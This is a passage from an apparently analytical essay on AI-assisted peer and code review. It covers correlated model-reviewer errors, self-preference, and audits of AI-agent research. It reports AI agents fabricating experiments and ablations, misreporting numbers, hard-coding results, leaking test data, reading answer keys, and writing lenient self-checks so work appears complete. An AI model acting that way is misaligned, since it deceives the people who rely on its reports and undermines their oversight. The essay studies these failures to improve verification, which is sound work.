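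### Reading code labelled as machine-written

People might also check work less carefully because a model wrote it, rather than because a model checked it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested this with an eye tracker in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*. They asked 32 software professionals to review four Python files, averaging 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as the output of a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a section with the label and others saw it without, so differences in the code cannot explain the result.

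Participants looked for longer at code labelled as a model's work. The label added about 15 seconds (60%) for a complex section of 25 lines, about five seconds (33%) for a section of six lines, and almost nothing for very simple code. This is fairly good evidence that participants did not relax when they thought a model had written the code.

It is less clear whether they read it more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues measured how far the eyes jumped between fixations, since short jumps suggest careful reading rather than skimming. The label did not change the length of the jumps, although many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. The researchers conclude that people spent more time but were no more thorough. That may be too pessimistic, because someone who reads a difficult passage twice may notice more without making shorter jumps. Khojah and colleagues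 cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs.

The label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their reviews. Participants may therefore have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not measure how many the participants found. No participant received a model's review, so the study does not show whether people check code less carefully when they think a model has already checked it.

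The study is also a reason to be cautious about self-reports in surveys. One test manager said they did not pay much attention to AI-labelled code unless they had time, but eye tracking showed that they spent longer on it. The ICML reviewers who said they had carefully verified a model's output may have been just as wrong about how carefully they checked, in either direction.

### When a model's help pays off

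The formula for joint recall can show what Tufano and colleagues' results imply. Developers found 50% of the planted issues alone ($h=0.5$) and GPT-4 found 42% ($m=0.42$). Suppose that they accepted true findings at the same rate as all findings, so that $a=0.89$. If the pair found 50%, then

$$0.5 = 0.89 \times 0.42 + 0.58\,h'$$

which gives $h' \approx 0.22$. With GPT-4's review in hand, developers therefore found only about a fifth of the issues that GPT-4 had missed. This mixes averages and medians, so it is a rough estimate.

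Developers with GPT-4's help found only 22% of the issues it missed, but that doesn't necessarily mean they searched less. If whether GPT-4 finds an issue is unrelated to whether people find it, developers working alone would have found half of GPT-4's misses, and the drop to 22% would be a large loss of scrutiny. But if developers working alone would have found 89% of the issues GPT-4 found, they would also have found only 22% of its misses, and there would be no loss. To tell which is true, researchers would need to compare how often developers with and without GPT-4's help found each issue it missed.

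In either case, a better model would probably help. The best code reviewer tested by Yang and colleagues found 71.9% of real bugs. If people behaved just as they did with GPT-4, then

$$R = 0.89 \times 0.719 + 0.281 \times 0.22 \approx 0.70$$

so the pair would find 70% of errors instead of 50%. The model alone would find slightly more than the pair, because people would wrongly reject more true findings than they added. They would still be useful for removing false alarms. The two tests used very different code, though, so these figures only illustrate how the balance changes.

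In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, ChatGPT could hardly have helped much. Human-only teams found about 22% of the known errors, and AI-led teams, a rough stand-in for the model alone, found 7%. Even if AI-assisted teams had searched as carefully as human-only teams and accepted every correct finding from ChatGPT, they would have found only about 27%. They actually found about 18%, which corresponds to finding 12% of the errors that ChatGPT missed. If teams kept checking at that level, a model would have to find about 11% of the errors for them to match human-only teams, and current models should do that easily.

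Model help can increase the share of errors found overall while reducing the share of the hardest errors found. Yang and colleagues found that model reviewers do worse on large, varied code changes and on bugs that require knowledge of other parts of the project. Suppose a model finds 90% of simple bugs but only 20% of these harder ones, and people working alone find half of both kinds. With the same $a$ and $h'$ as before, the pair would find 82% of the simple bugs but only 35% of the harder ones. If both kinds were equally common, total recall would rise from 50% to 59%, even though people would miss more of the harder bugs. Something similar might explain why Brodeur and colleagues' AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors but not fewer minor ones.

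Model help is most useful for checks that nobody would otherwise do. Journal reviewers rarely read a paper's code, so they catch almost no coding errors, and model help can hardly reduce how much they check. The scientists in the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues commented several times that models had opened the code when a human reviewer would not have. In one case, checking the code confirmed a model's claim of data leakage, where information from the test data gets into the training data.

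### Ways to keep people searching

Tufano and colleagues recommend that people finish their own review before they see the model's. The AAAI conference and the Alignment journal chose the same order for paper reviews. None of the experiments on code and data analysis described here tested this order, so its effect on the number of errors found is unknown.

The gain could still be large. If the developers in Tufano and colleagues' study had first found 50% of the issues alone and then accepted 89% of GPT-4's true findings, they would have found between 50% and 87% in total, depending on how many issues they and GPT-4 had both found. If people and GPT-4 find issues independently, the total would be about 69%. These estimates assume that people review just as carefully when they know a model's report will follow.

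Human reviewers and models may raise few of the same issues. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's comments with 447 suggestions that human reviewers had made on the same code. ChatGPT made only 10% of those suggestions, but about 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful. This is a reason to add a model's review after a human one, although most of the additional comments would waste the reviewer's time. The suggestions concerned code quality in general, so the overlap on serious bugs could be higher.

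The general idea has some experimental support from other kinds of work. Brodeur and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think for themselves before they accept a suggestion, can reduce overreliance on AI advice. Requiring reviewers to write down their own findings first would work in much the same way, but it takes more time, and a reviewer in a hurry could satisfy the rule with a few careless notes.

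The largest measured improvement came from giving people a better review. Developers given the complete review, which listed every planted issue, usually found them all because they accepted nearly everything in it. Accepting a review's findings would not help them catch issues missing from an excellent but incomplete one.

Changing the order in which people read the code might help them find bugs the model missed. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment with 106 participants in which people were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. A review tool could therefore start people on complex files that the model had not flagged, and show the model's findings afterwards. Nobody seems to have tested this with a model's report, but a team could easily do so by planting a few bugs, leaving them out of the report and counting how many its reviewers still find.

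## Whether model reviewers share blind spots and favour machine-written work

A journal worried about what one model misses could add a second model instead of a person, but this helps only if the two models miss different errors. Reviewers' errors are correlated when they misjudge the same papers, or overlook the same mistakes, more often than they would by chance.

Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour machine-written work, is a separate problem from shared blind spots. Two models could share every blind spot and still treat human and machine-written papers alike, and one model could overrate machine-written papers even if no other model did.

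### Eight models on 1,404 submissions

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller et al., 3 December 2026) is the most direct test of correlated errors in peer review. Mueller and colleagues had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. They followed the models through independent review, author rebuttal, discussion and the area chair's decision, and compared what the models did at each stage with what people had done.

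A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did, and Kimi K3 did best. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. Together, the eight reviews still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

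According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), after the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. In a separate experiment, nine models made the final decision on submissions. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. This comparison favours the human reviews, because the conferences had based their decisions on them.

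Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, including using a more varied set of models, pointing out the weaknesses the models had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. The researchers conclude that AI reviews are useful for raising concerns, but warn against letting a panel of models score papers without a person involved.

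The study measures errors against human judgement, which can be wrong. If all eight models noticed a real flaw that the human reviewers missed, their low scores would count as a shared error. The models also get no credit in the main count of missed weaknesses for problems that only they raised. But the models may have seen some of these papers and their public reviews in training, which would make the panel look better than it is.

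A miss rate of 33% to 47% is hard to judge. In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, one model raised 27.1% of a given human reviewer's points. If eight such models worked independently and every point were equally easy to find, together they would raise about 92% ($1-0.729^8$), far more than the 53% to 67% that Mueller and colleagues found. However, the two studies used different papers, and some human points are so unusual that a panel of eight other people would probably miss many of them too.

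### The effective number of reviewers

A standard formula links the correlation between reviewers' errors to the value of a panel. Suppose that each of $n$ reviewers gives a paper its true score plus an error. The errors all have variance $\sigma^2$, and any two reviewers' errors have correlation $r$. The error in the average score then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

With $k$ independent reviewers, the variance would be $\sigma^2/k$. Setting the two equal and solving for $k$ gives the effective number of reviewers:

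$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

If eight models are worth 2.7 reviewers, the middle of the reported range, then $1+7r = 8/2.7 \approx 2.96$, so the correlation $r$ is about 0.28. At that correlation, extra models soon add very little, and no panel, however large, could be worth more than $1/r$, or about 3.6 reviewers.

| Reviewers on the panel | $r=0.1$ | $r=0.28$ | $r=0.44$ |
|---|---|---|---|
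| 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

*Effective number of independent reviewers at three levels of correlation.*

The 0.28 figure is only an illustration, because it was calculated as if the 2.7 human reviewers made independent errors, and human errors are correlated too. If people's errors had a correlation of 0.1, 2.7 people would be equivalent to 2.3 independent reviewers, and the models' correlation would have to be about 0.35. If people's errors had a correlation of 0.2, the models' correlation would have to be about 0.42. Both pairs fit the finding that models' errors are two to four times as correlated as people's.

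*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar result outside peer review. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge the logical relation between short texts, and compared their answers with those of 100 people per item. Together, the nine models provided about as much information as two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 in the formula.

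Models can have correlated errors and still give very different scores on average. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, six reviewers rated the same 150 papers, and their average ratings ranged from 3.95 for the strictest to 8.43 for the most generous. Adding a fixed amount to every score does not change a correlation, so a strict model and a generous one can still overrate the same papers relative to the rest. A conference that picks models because their average scores differ may gain little independence.

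### Pooling findings and averaging scores

Litvak's planted-error test seems to be evidence against shared blind spots. The best system found 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together found 93. Litvak concludes that models are only partly correlated in what they catch, and that combining them is a good way to find more errors.

Much of the difference comes from how the two studies combine reviewers. Pooling the models' findings into one list keeps an error in the paper that only one model found, while averaging their scores loses most of that information. If one of eight models finds a fatal flaw and lowers its score by four points, the average falls by only half a point, which an area chair could easily overlook. If all eight models overrate a paper for the same reason, averaging does nothing to correct it.

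Correlation still limits what pooling can achieve. If two systems each find a share $m$ of the errors, and $r$ is now the correlation between their catches, at least one of them finds

$$1-(1-m)^2-r\,m(1-m)$$

of the errors. With $m=0.6$, two independent systems would find 84%. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the correlations between pairs of six systems on astrophysics papers ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. At those values, the pair would find between 71% and 79%. That is still clearly better than the 60% that one system finds alone. Some of the six were the same tool with a different prompt, so systems with less in common might do better.

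Litvak's test also provides evidence of shared blind spots. All 11 systems on its leaderboard missed the same seven of the 100 errors, and all seven were omissions. If the systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all 11 missing a given error would have been about one in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have found all 100.

The choice of the second system matters more than the number of systems. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, and most of the gain from pooling came from the first few systems Litvak added. The most useful addition to the best model was Refine.ink, which found only 57 errors on its own. GPT-5.5 without reasoning found 66, but presumably many of the same ones as GPT-5.5 with reasoning. A journal should therefore choose a second tool for the errors it finds that the first one misses, though Refine.ink cost far more per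 paper than the general models.

Pooling also creates much more to read. The 11 systems returned 3,641 findings for ten papers, or about 364 per paper, compared with 51 for the best system alone. Many were presumably duplicates. A journal could shorten the list by keeping only the findings that two systems share, but it would lose the errors that only one system found. If two systems each find 60% of errors, with a correlation of 0.3, the pooled list contains 77% of the errors and the shared findings only 43%.

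Mueller and colleagues also pooled the reviews when they counted weaknesses, so pooling alone does not explain why the models in one study missed 7% and those in the other missed at least a third. The remaining gap probably comes from what the studies counted. A planted error is a definite mistake in the text, whereas human reviewers also complain that an idea is not new or that a result matters little. Models may share a weakness in judging novelty and still differ in which wrong numbers they spot.

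### Hard errors and blind spots

Models may miss the same error because it is hard for anyone to find, or because they all lack something that people have. The reason makes no difference for a panel made up only of models, but it matters a great deal to a journal deciding whether to keep human reviewers, because people can make up for only the second kind of miss.

Models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time. Models with the same provider or architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.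 Better model reviewers will miss fewer errors, but they may increasingly miss the same ones.

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, argues that item difficulty explains most of the agreement between models. Across 27,842 test items, the median agreement was 0.498 after allowing for chance. Once Zinner adjusted for each item's difficulty, the median correlation between the models' remaining errors was −0.018, or practically zero. The groups of models that failed together hardly matched the companies that made them, so using models from several companies is a poor guarantee of independence.

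But this kind of adjustment can hide a blind spot that every model has. It estimates an item's difficulty from how the tested models do on it, so an item that they all fail counts as hard, even if most people would find it easy. Litvak's seven deleted passages would look like very hard items. The analysis is good evidence against small groups of models sharing errors that other models don't make, but it provides little evidence about whether models as a group differ from people.

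To find out whether people and models miss the same errors, researchers have to test both on the same items. In Yang and colleagues' study of real bugs, human reviewers had caught half of the bugs in the sample. Claude Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that people had caught and 35.8% of those they had not. Some bugs are therefore hard for both, but people still caught roughly 36% of the bugs that the model missed, compared with 50% of all bugs.

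The evidence for papers is less exact. The human reviewers in Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study did not share the models' recurring weaknesses, and Jiang found that GPT and Claude models both criticised the appendix far more than people did. A second model with the same tendencies would probably add less than a person who concentrates on the main argument.

### Machine-written papers in a simulated conference

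Self-preference could lead model reviewers to accept weak papers written by other models. In *LLM-REVAL*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference to test this. They took 100 human-written ICLR papers on ten topics and had DeepSeek models write papers from the same keywords. To save time, the models predicted the results of their experiments instead of running them. A reviewing system, also built on a DeepSeek model, then played the roles of three reviewers, the authors and an area chair. A paper needed an average score of 6 to be accepted.

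| Outcome | Human papers | Machine-written papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (1–10) | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Scored higher than the other paper on the same keywords | 26% | 66% |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |

*Results of the first round of reviewing, from Li and colleagues.*

Reviewing systems built on GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 showed the same pattern, so this was more than DeepSeek models liking DeepSeek's own writing.

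Li and colleagues had people compare the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in the model's scores, where the machine-written papers averaged 6.5 and the human ones 5.68. People preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the machine-written one in 33.3%, so they often disagreed with the model on these pairs. Fifteen pairs are too few to establish that people prefer human papers. Any bias in the model would also be strongest in these pairs, so people may have agreed with it more often on the other 85.

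Writing style seems to be one cause. When Li and colleagues had a model rephrase 40% of the text of human papers without changing the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Baumann and colleagues also raised model reviewers' scores this way, though some of the increase may be justified if the rephrasing made the papers clearer.

Li and colleagues also think model reviewers are biased against critical topics. Human papers whose abstracts contained more negative words, such as those about risks or bias, got lower scores. After five rounds of revision the system still rejected 5% of the human papers, whereas it had accepted every machine-written paper after two. This evidence is weaker because the low scores may have been fair. ICLR's reviewers had given the rejected human papers only about 5 out of 10.

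Invented results could also have helped the machine-written papers, because a model can make up results that are tidier than real ones. But the people who compared the papers saw the same results and were less impressed than the model reviewers.

### Leniency towards weak papers

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for self-preference in real reviewing, using more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They counted a text as model-assisted if its vocabulary suggested that a model had produced more than 15% of it. At first, the ICLR data seem to confirm the worry:

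| Paper | Human review | Model-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| Model-assisted | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

*Average ratings at ICLR 2024 and 2025, from Sharma and colleagues.*

Reviewers who used a model gave higher scores to all papers, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for model-assisted papers. After adjusting for subject area, this extra increase was 0.376 points (95% interval 0.221 to 0.532). These figures compare reviews of different papers. When Sharma and colleagues compared human and model-assisted reviews of the same paper, using the 10,945 papers that had both, the extra increase shrank to 0.096 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.058).

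A general leniency towards weak papers could account for what remains. Sharma and colleagues used one human review of each paper to sort the papers by quality. Model-assisted reviews rated papers in the lowest band 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the other human reviews did, and hardly differed from them on better papers. In this analysis, 52% of the model-assisted papers were in the lowest band, but only 27.5% of the human papers. A reviewer who adds 0.45 points to every weak paper, whoever wrote it, would then seem to favour model-assisted papers by

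$$0.45 \times (0.52-0.275) \approx 0.11$$

points, which is very close to the 0.096 that Sharma and colleagues found.

A comparison of reviews of the same paper within each quality band found no significant preference in any band. However, the bands contained only 29 to 173 model-assisted papers, so the comparison could have missed a modest preference. Another analysis in the same study, which compared different papers within a band, did find a preference of about 0.5 points among papers of middling quality. Half a point is most likely to change the decision on those papers, so the question deserves a larger study.

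Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review a sample of ICLR 2025 papers on its own, and almost all its ratings fell between 6 and 7, regardless of quality. It scored human-written papers 1.6 points higher than human reviewers had, and model-assisted papers 2.2 points higher. The 0.6-point difference between the two kinds of paper disappeared among accepted papers, which again suggests that the model is lenient towards weak work. Human reviewers who used a model were only 0.2 to 0.3 points more generous than those who did not. Either they corrected most of the model's leniency, or they used it only for wording.

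Area chairs do not seem to have copied the models either. Acting as an area chair, GPT-4o read the reviews of 230 ICLR papers and recommended accepting only 19.1%, whereas the real chairs accepted 46.5%. Yet among papers with the same scores, chairs who used a model were slightly more likely to accept a paper than other chairs.

But leniency cannot explain the results of the simulated conference. Being too lenient with weak papers narrows the gap between weak and strong ones, but it doesn't put the weak ones on top. Li and colleagues' reviewers ranked machine-written papers above human ones, so something in those papers must have raised their ranking, and the rephrasing test suggests that style was part of it. The two studies also differed in how much people were involved. Sharma and colleagues mostly studied research that people had done and partly written with a model, and a person was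 responsible for each review, whereas Li and colleagues had models do the research, writing and reviewing.

Together, the two studies suggest that model reviewers slightly favour machine-written prose, by perhaps a quarter of a point, and that little of this preference carries over into the reviews of humans who use models. Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025. Most of the newer models that Hamroun tested were harsh even on published articles, so leniency may matter less now. A harsh model could still favour machine-written prose, because it can score all papers low and still rank the machine-written ones higher.

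### Models judging their own work

Current models still overrate their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. The tasks were not paper reviews, so a conference cannot use the result to estimate how far model reviewers would shift its scores. But the result does mean a research team should not let the model that wrote an analysis decide whether the analysis is good enough.

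A model can also seem to favour its own work because of its blind spots. Suppose a human-written paper and a machine-written paper each contain ten errors. A model reviewer finds six in the human-written paper but only three in the machine-written one, because it may miss errors that a similar model missed while writing. The machine-written paper then gets the higher score, even if the reviewer does not prefer its style.

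Researchers could distinguish a bias towards machine-written style from shared blind spots by planting identical errors in human and machine-written papers. If a model found the planted errors equally often in both but still scored the machine-written papers higher than experts did, a bias towards their style would be the likelier cause. If it also missed more of the errors that models had made themselves than of equally serious human ones, it would share the author's blind spots. A conference could reduce the style bias by having one model rewrite every paper in the same style before review. Shared blind spots would remain, and addressing them would require a reviewer that fails in different ways from the author.

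## What a reviewer who reads only the paper misses in machine-made research

A second reviewer, whether a person or a model, can't find a fault that doesn't show in the text. Such faults are common when AI agents run a study and write the paper. The paper can describe an experiment the agents never ran, or give a result from the wrong run, and still read well.

### Comparing 135 papers with their logs

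*Into the Unknown*, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and several partner institutions released in October 2026, gives an idea of how common such problems are. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. Each of nine AI agents attempted all 15, with the original paper, code and data, internet access and no time limit. The agents had to submit a paper, their code and their run logs, and the instructions warned that the paper's numbers had to match the logs.

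GPT-6 Astra then checked each submission four times against a list of integrity conditions, using the code and logs as well as the paper. Of the 135 papers, 114 broke at least one condition.

| Fault | Papers | What a reader needs to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Paper does not match the code | 90 | Code |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 | Logs |
| False claims of completed work | 68 | Logs |
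| Agent used the final test data during development | 23 | Code and logs |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | Sometimes only the paper |
| Misreported results for the older method | 15 | Original paper or logs |
| Results typed into the code instead of computed | 2 | Code |

*Integrity faults in the Into the Unknown papers, some of which had several. The last column is an inference from the nature of each fault.*

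Nobody looked for these faults in the papers alone, so the study doesn't measure how many a reviewer who reads only the paper would miss. But the three most common faults are all differences between the paper and another file. A reviewer without that file could find them only if the paper also contradicted itself.

A paper failed the check if it broke a single condition. Even if meeting 90% of the conditions had been enough, 104 papers would have failed. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. Newer models did better, since Opus 5 met 60% of the conditions and Opus 5.5 met 90%.

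GPT-6 Astra judged its own papers here, so self-preference may have helped it. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a model from another company regrade 30 of the submissions. The second model ranked the agents' makers in the same order but passed twice as many submissions as GPT-6 Astra had, so the figure of 114 depends partly on the judge.

The agents' own checks often repeated the mistakes they should have caught. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four kinds of mathematical function at two settings, but its script covered only one setting. It then based its completeness check on the script instead of the plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete when four were missing. The researchers found overly lenient checks in 58 of the 64 submissions whose records they read closely.

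### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numerical claims in 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A reader is unlikely to notice such an error, because the number has a plausible size and the right number of decimals. Searching the files for the number would not help much either, since 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers would pass that test.

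A paper can also mislead even when every number in it is correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a case study in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, and little of the improvement remained without the selection.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether an older system, the AI Scientist v2, selects experiments by their test results. They gave it five candidate experiments and swapped the test results so that the candidate with the worst training results had the best test result. The system picked that candidate 49% of the time, but never picked it before the swap. If a paper reports only the selected experiment, its reader cannot tell how many candidates there were.

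In another experiment, Luo and colleagues secretly mislabeled 20% of the test data, so no honest method could score much above 80%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in two runs. In these and several other runs, it used only part of the data or made up a dataset, and it sometimes did not disclose this in its papers. A reviewer who saw only the paper would probably have been impressed.

### Invented experiments that raised the score

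A model reviewer can encourage fabrication. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a published paper and its code, looks for an improvement, runs experiments until the new method beats the old one, and writes a paper. Reviewers built on GPT-4o then comment on the draft, and the system revises it.

When a reviewer complained that there were too few ablation studies (experiments that remove parts of a method to see which ones matter), the system often invented some, and the review score then went up. Telling the system not to invent results was not enough. Giving it a detailed, structured summary of the real results helped more, but the researchers still found final papers that reported side experiments the system had never run.

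Miyai and colleagues conclude, without measuring a detection rate, that current model reviewers cannot detect a mismatch between the results a paper describes and the actual results. They argue that the reviewers see only the manuscript and would have nothing to compare it with, even if all its ablation studies were fictional.

They also used another model reviewer to score six drafts for each starting paper. For one starting paper, some drafts scored higher than the one the researchers chose, and these contained more invented numbers and claims. That is too few drafts to show that fabrication usually raises scores. But a research team that generates many drafts and keeps the one with the best model review may well select for fabrication.

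### Why a coherent paper is weak evidence

A reviewer who reads only the paper can catch incoherence, such as contradictory numbers and unsupported conclusions. But models write coherent papers whether or not the experiments took place. Coherence was probably better evidence that the experiments had been done when people wrote the papers, because people find it hard to give a detailed and consistent account of work they haven't done.

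High ratings from model reviewers can't alone show whether a paper's experiments happened as described. Pfister (2026) reports in *ScientistTwo* that AI reviewers gave papers by a fully autonomous system higher average ratings than human papers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports that deliberately fabricated papers can also get favourable model reviews.

The audit by Luo and colleagues shows that a paper's text reveals little about flaws in machine-made research. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked machine-made studies for four flaws. For each flaw, half the studies had it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

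| Flaw | Paper alone | Paper, code and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data leaked into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best test result | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

*Accuracy of the audit, from Luo and colleagues.*

The result for leaked data was almost inevitable, because Luo and colleagues created these cases by changing the code and logs, apparently without changing the paper. But the model also did little better than guessing on selective reporting, which the systems had done unprompted. In the later version of this audit, accuracy from the paper alone was still close to guessing.

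The same data show what a clean review is worth. With the share of flawed papers $\pi$, the recall $r$ and the false-alarm rate $f$ from the earlier calculation, the share of unflagged papers that are flawed is

$$\frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

When the model read only the paper, it flagged 47.0% of the flawed studies and 44.3% of the sound ones. If half of all studies are flawed, 49% of the studies it cleared would be flawed, so its approval barely lowers the chance that a study is flawed. When it also had the code and logs, it flagged 78.3% of the flawed studies and 30.0% of the sound ones. Under the same assumption, only 24% of the studies it cleared would be flawed.

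### Reading and running code in a society of agents

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a November 2026 study that compared reading papers with running code on a larger scale. For the study, 35 laboratories let 936 agents do research for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies with code and data and reviewed each other's work, some of it for a journal that one of the laboratories founded.

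The journal's referees, who read only the text, caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. An editor would therefore have learned almost nothing from their objections about which drafts hid a problem. The corrected versions stated the limitation, and the referees apparently objected because they saw it mentioned. The objection may still have been fair, since admitting a limitation does not remove it.

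When the referees were unavailable, the journal's agent editor read the code of three submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it found a serious mismatch in each. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent found leaked answers in its own study and withdrew it. Without the leak, the study's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%.

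A guest editor also turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned a study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees could therefore tell to some extent which problems were serious, but the editor had to run the scripts to find out which major criticisms overturned a main conclusion.

Running code does not catch every fault. In 68% of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, the researchers treated this as proof that there was no effect. Rerunning the code would only reproduce the numbers, but a careful reader can spot the mistake in the abstract.

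Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that AI agents' research was more rigorous than humans'. According to Maier, two Gemini models made this comparison from the text alone. They rated 202 agent studies about two points higher on a ten-point scale for experimental rigour than matched human preprints. Ratings based only on the text partly measure how rigorous a paper sounds.

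The agents' numbers seem to have been reliable, though. When agents recomputed headline findings from the saved output files, they reproduced every claim they tested. The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them, which may explain why they did much better than the agents in *Into the Unknown*.

### Whether people do better from the same text

Agents4Science, an October 2025 conference for research led by AI, allows a rough comparison of human and model reviewers. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report that three models reviewed all 253 complete submissions. The organisers had adjusted the models' instructions to bring the models' scores on ICLR papers from 2022 and 2025 closer to the human scores. Human experts then reviewed the 79 submissions with the best average scores,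 without seeing the models' reviews.

| Reviewer | Average score, all papers (1–6) | Average gap from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

*The model reviewers at Agents4Science, from Bianchi, Queen and colleagues.*

The models did well at finding contradictions. One found that a statistic was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table, and all three found that another paper's abstract did not match its contents. But Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the authors had either not finished the experiments on all three datasets or shown only the good results. The human reviewer had noticed an omission, and models also have trouble finding omissions in planted-error tests.

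This was only a suspicion, and the reviewer could not have confirmed it from the paper. The experts saw only papers the models had liked, so they would probably have seemed more sceptical than the models even if they were no better at judging papers. The calibration may not have helped much, because it used papers from a conference where people do most of the research.

The model reviewers at Agents4Science also praised earlier papers by Jr. AI Scientist for their comprehensive ablation studies. When Miyai and colleagues compared the system's newer papers with the code and result files, they found invented experiments in this kind of section. They warn that human reviewers could easily miss these too, because people look most closely at the main results.

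Specialist knowledge helps more when the fault is in the method. In one project, Jr. AI Scientist had to improve a method for telling images of familiar classes from images of unfamiliar ones. The usual test code processes the two kinds in separate batches. The agent adjusted its scores using the average of each batch, which let information about the kind of image into the scores. Miyai and colleagues say that a human expert would recognise this mistake immediately. An expert might catch it without the code if the paper described the adjustment, but if the paper left it out, the expert would see only an impressive gain.

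People can also judge an argument better than a model that has more information. For *Into the Unknown*, scientists read some of the agents' papers without knowing which agent had written them. One complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it motivated the new method. GPT-6 Astra, which also had the code and logs, had rated the paper's use of earlier work as substantive. The scientists answered questions about the papers' quality, not their honesty, so their answers don't show how many false claims they noticed.

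No study described here gave people and models the same machine-made papers without the code and counted the hidden faults each found. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) comes close, with a trial in which eight machine-learning researchers, split into two groups, look for errors in a machine-made paper. But both groups get the code, and the trial tests whether adding an AI auditor helps them further.

People are probably better at noticing that something is missing, but they still need the files to find out whether the agent did the work. Those files have to include a record of the run because, as Ding and colleagues point out, the code can look the same whether or not it produced the reported result.

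## Requiring critiques that point to evidence or run as tests

A model reviewer with the code, data and logs can check much more than one that reads only the paper, but a person still has to decide whether its findings are true. One way to make this easier is to let the model report a finding only if it supplies evidence that a person can check quickly. An evidence-grounded critique cites the exact passage, line of code, number or source it relies on. An executable critique includes a test or script that anyone can run to check for the fault. Ideally, people could then use the model's findings without having to trust the model.

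### One suspicion in three forms

Suppose a study trains a model to predict which hospital patients will return within a month, tests it on 2,000 hospital visits and reports 90% accuracy. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A model reviewer suspects that some patients are in both the training data and the test data, so the prediction model may simply remember them. The reviewer could raise this in three ways:

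- **A vague remark:** "The authors should make sure there is no data leakage."
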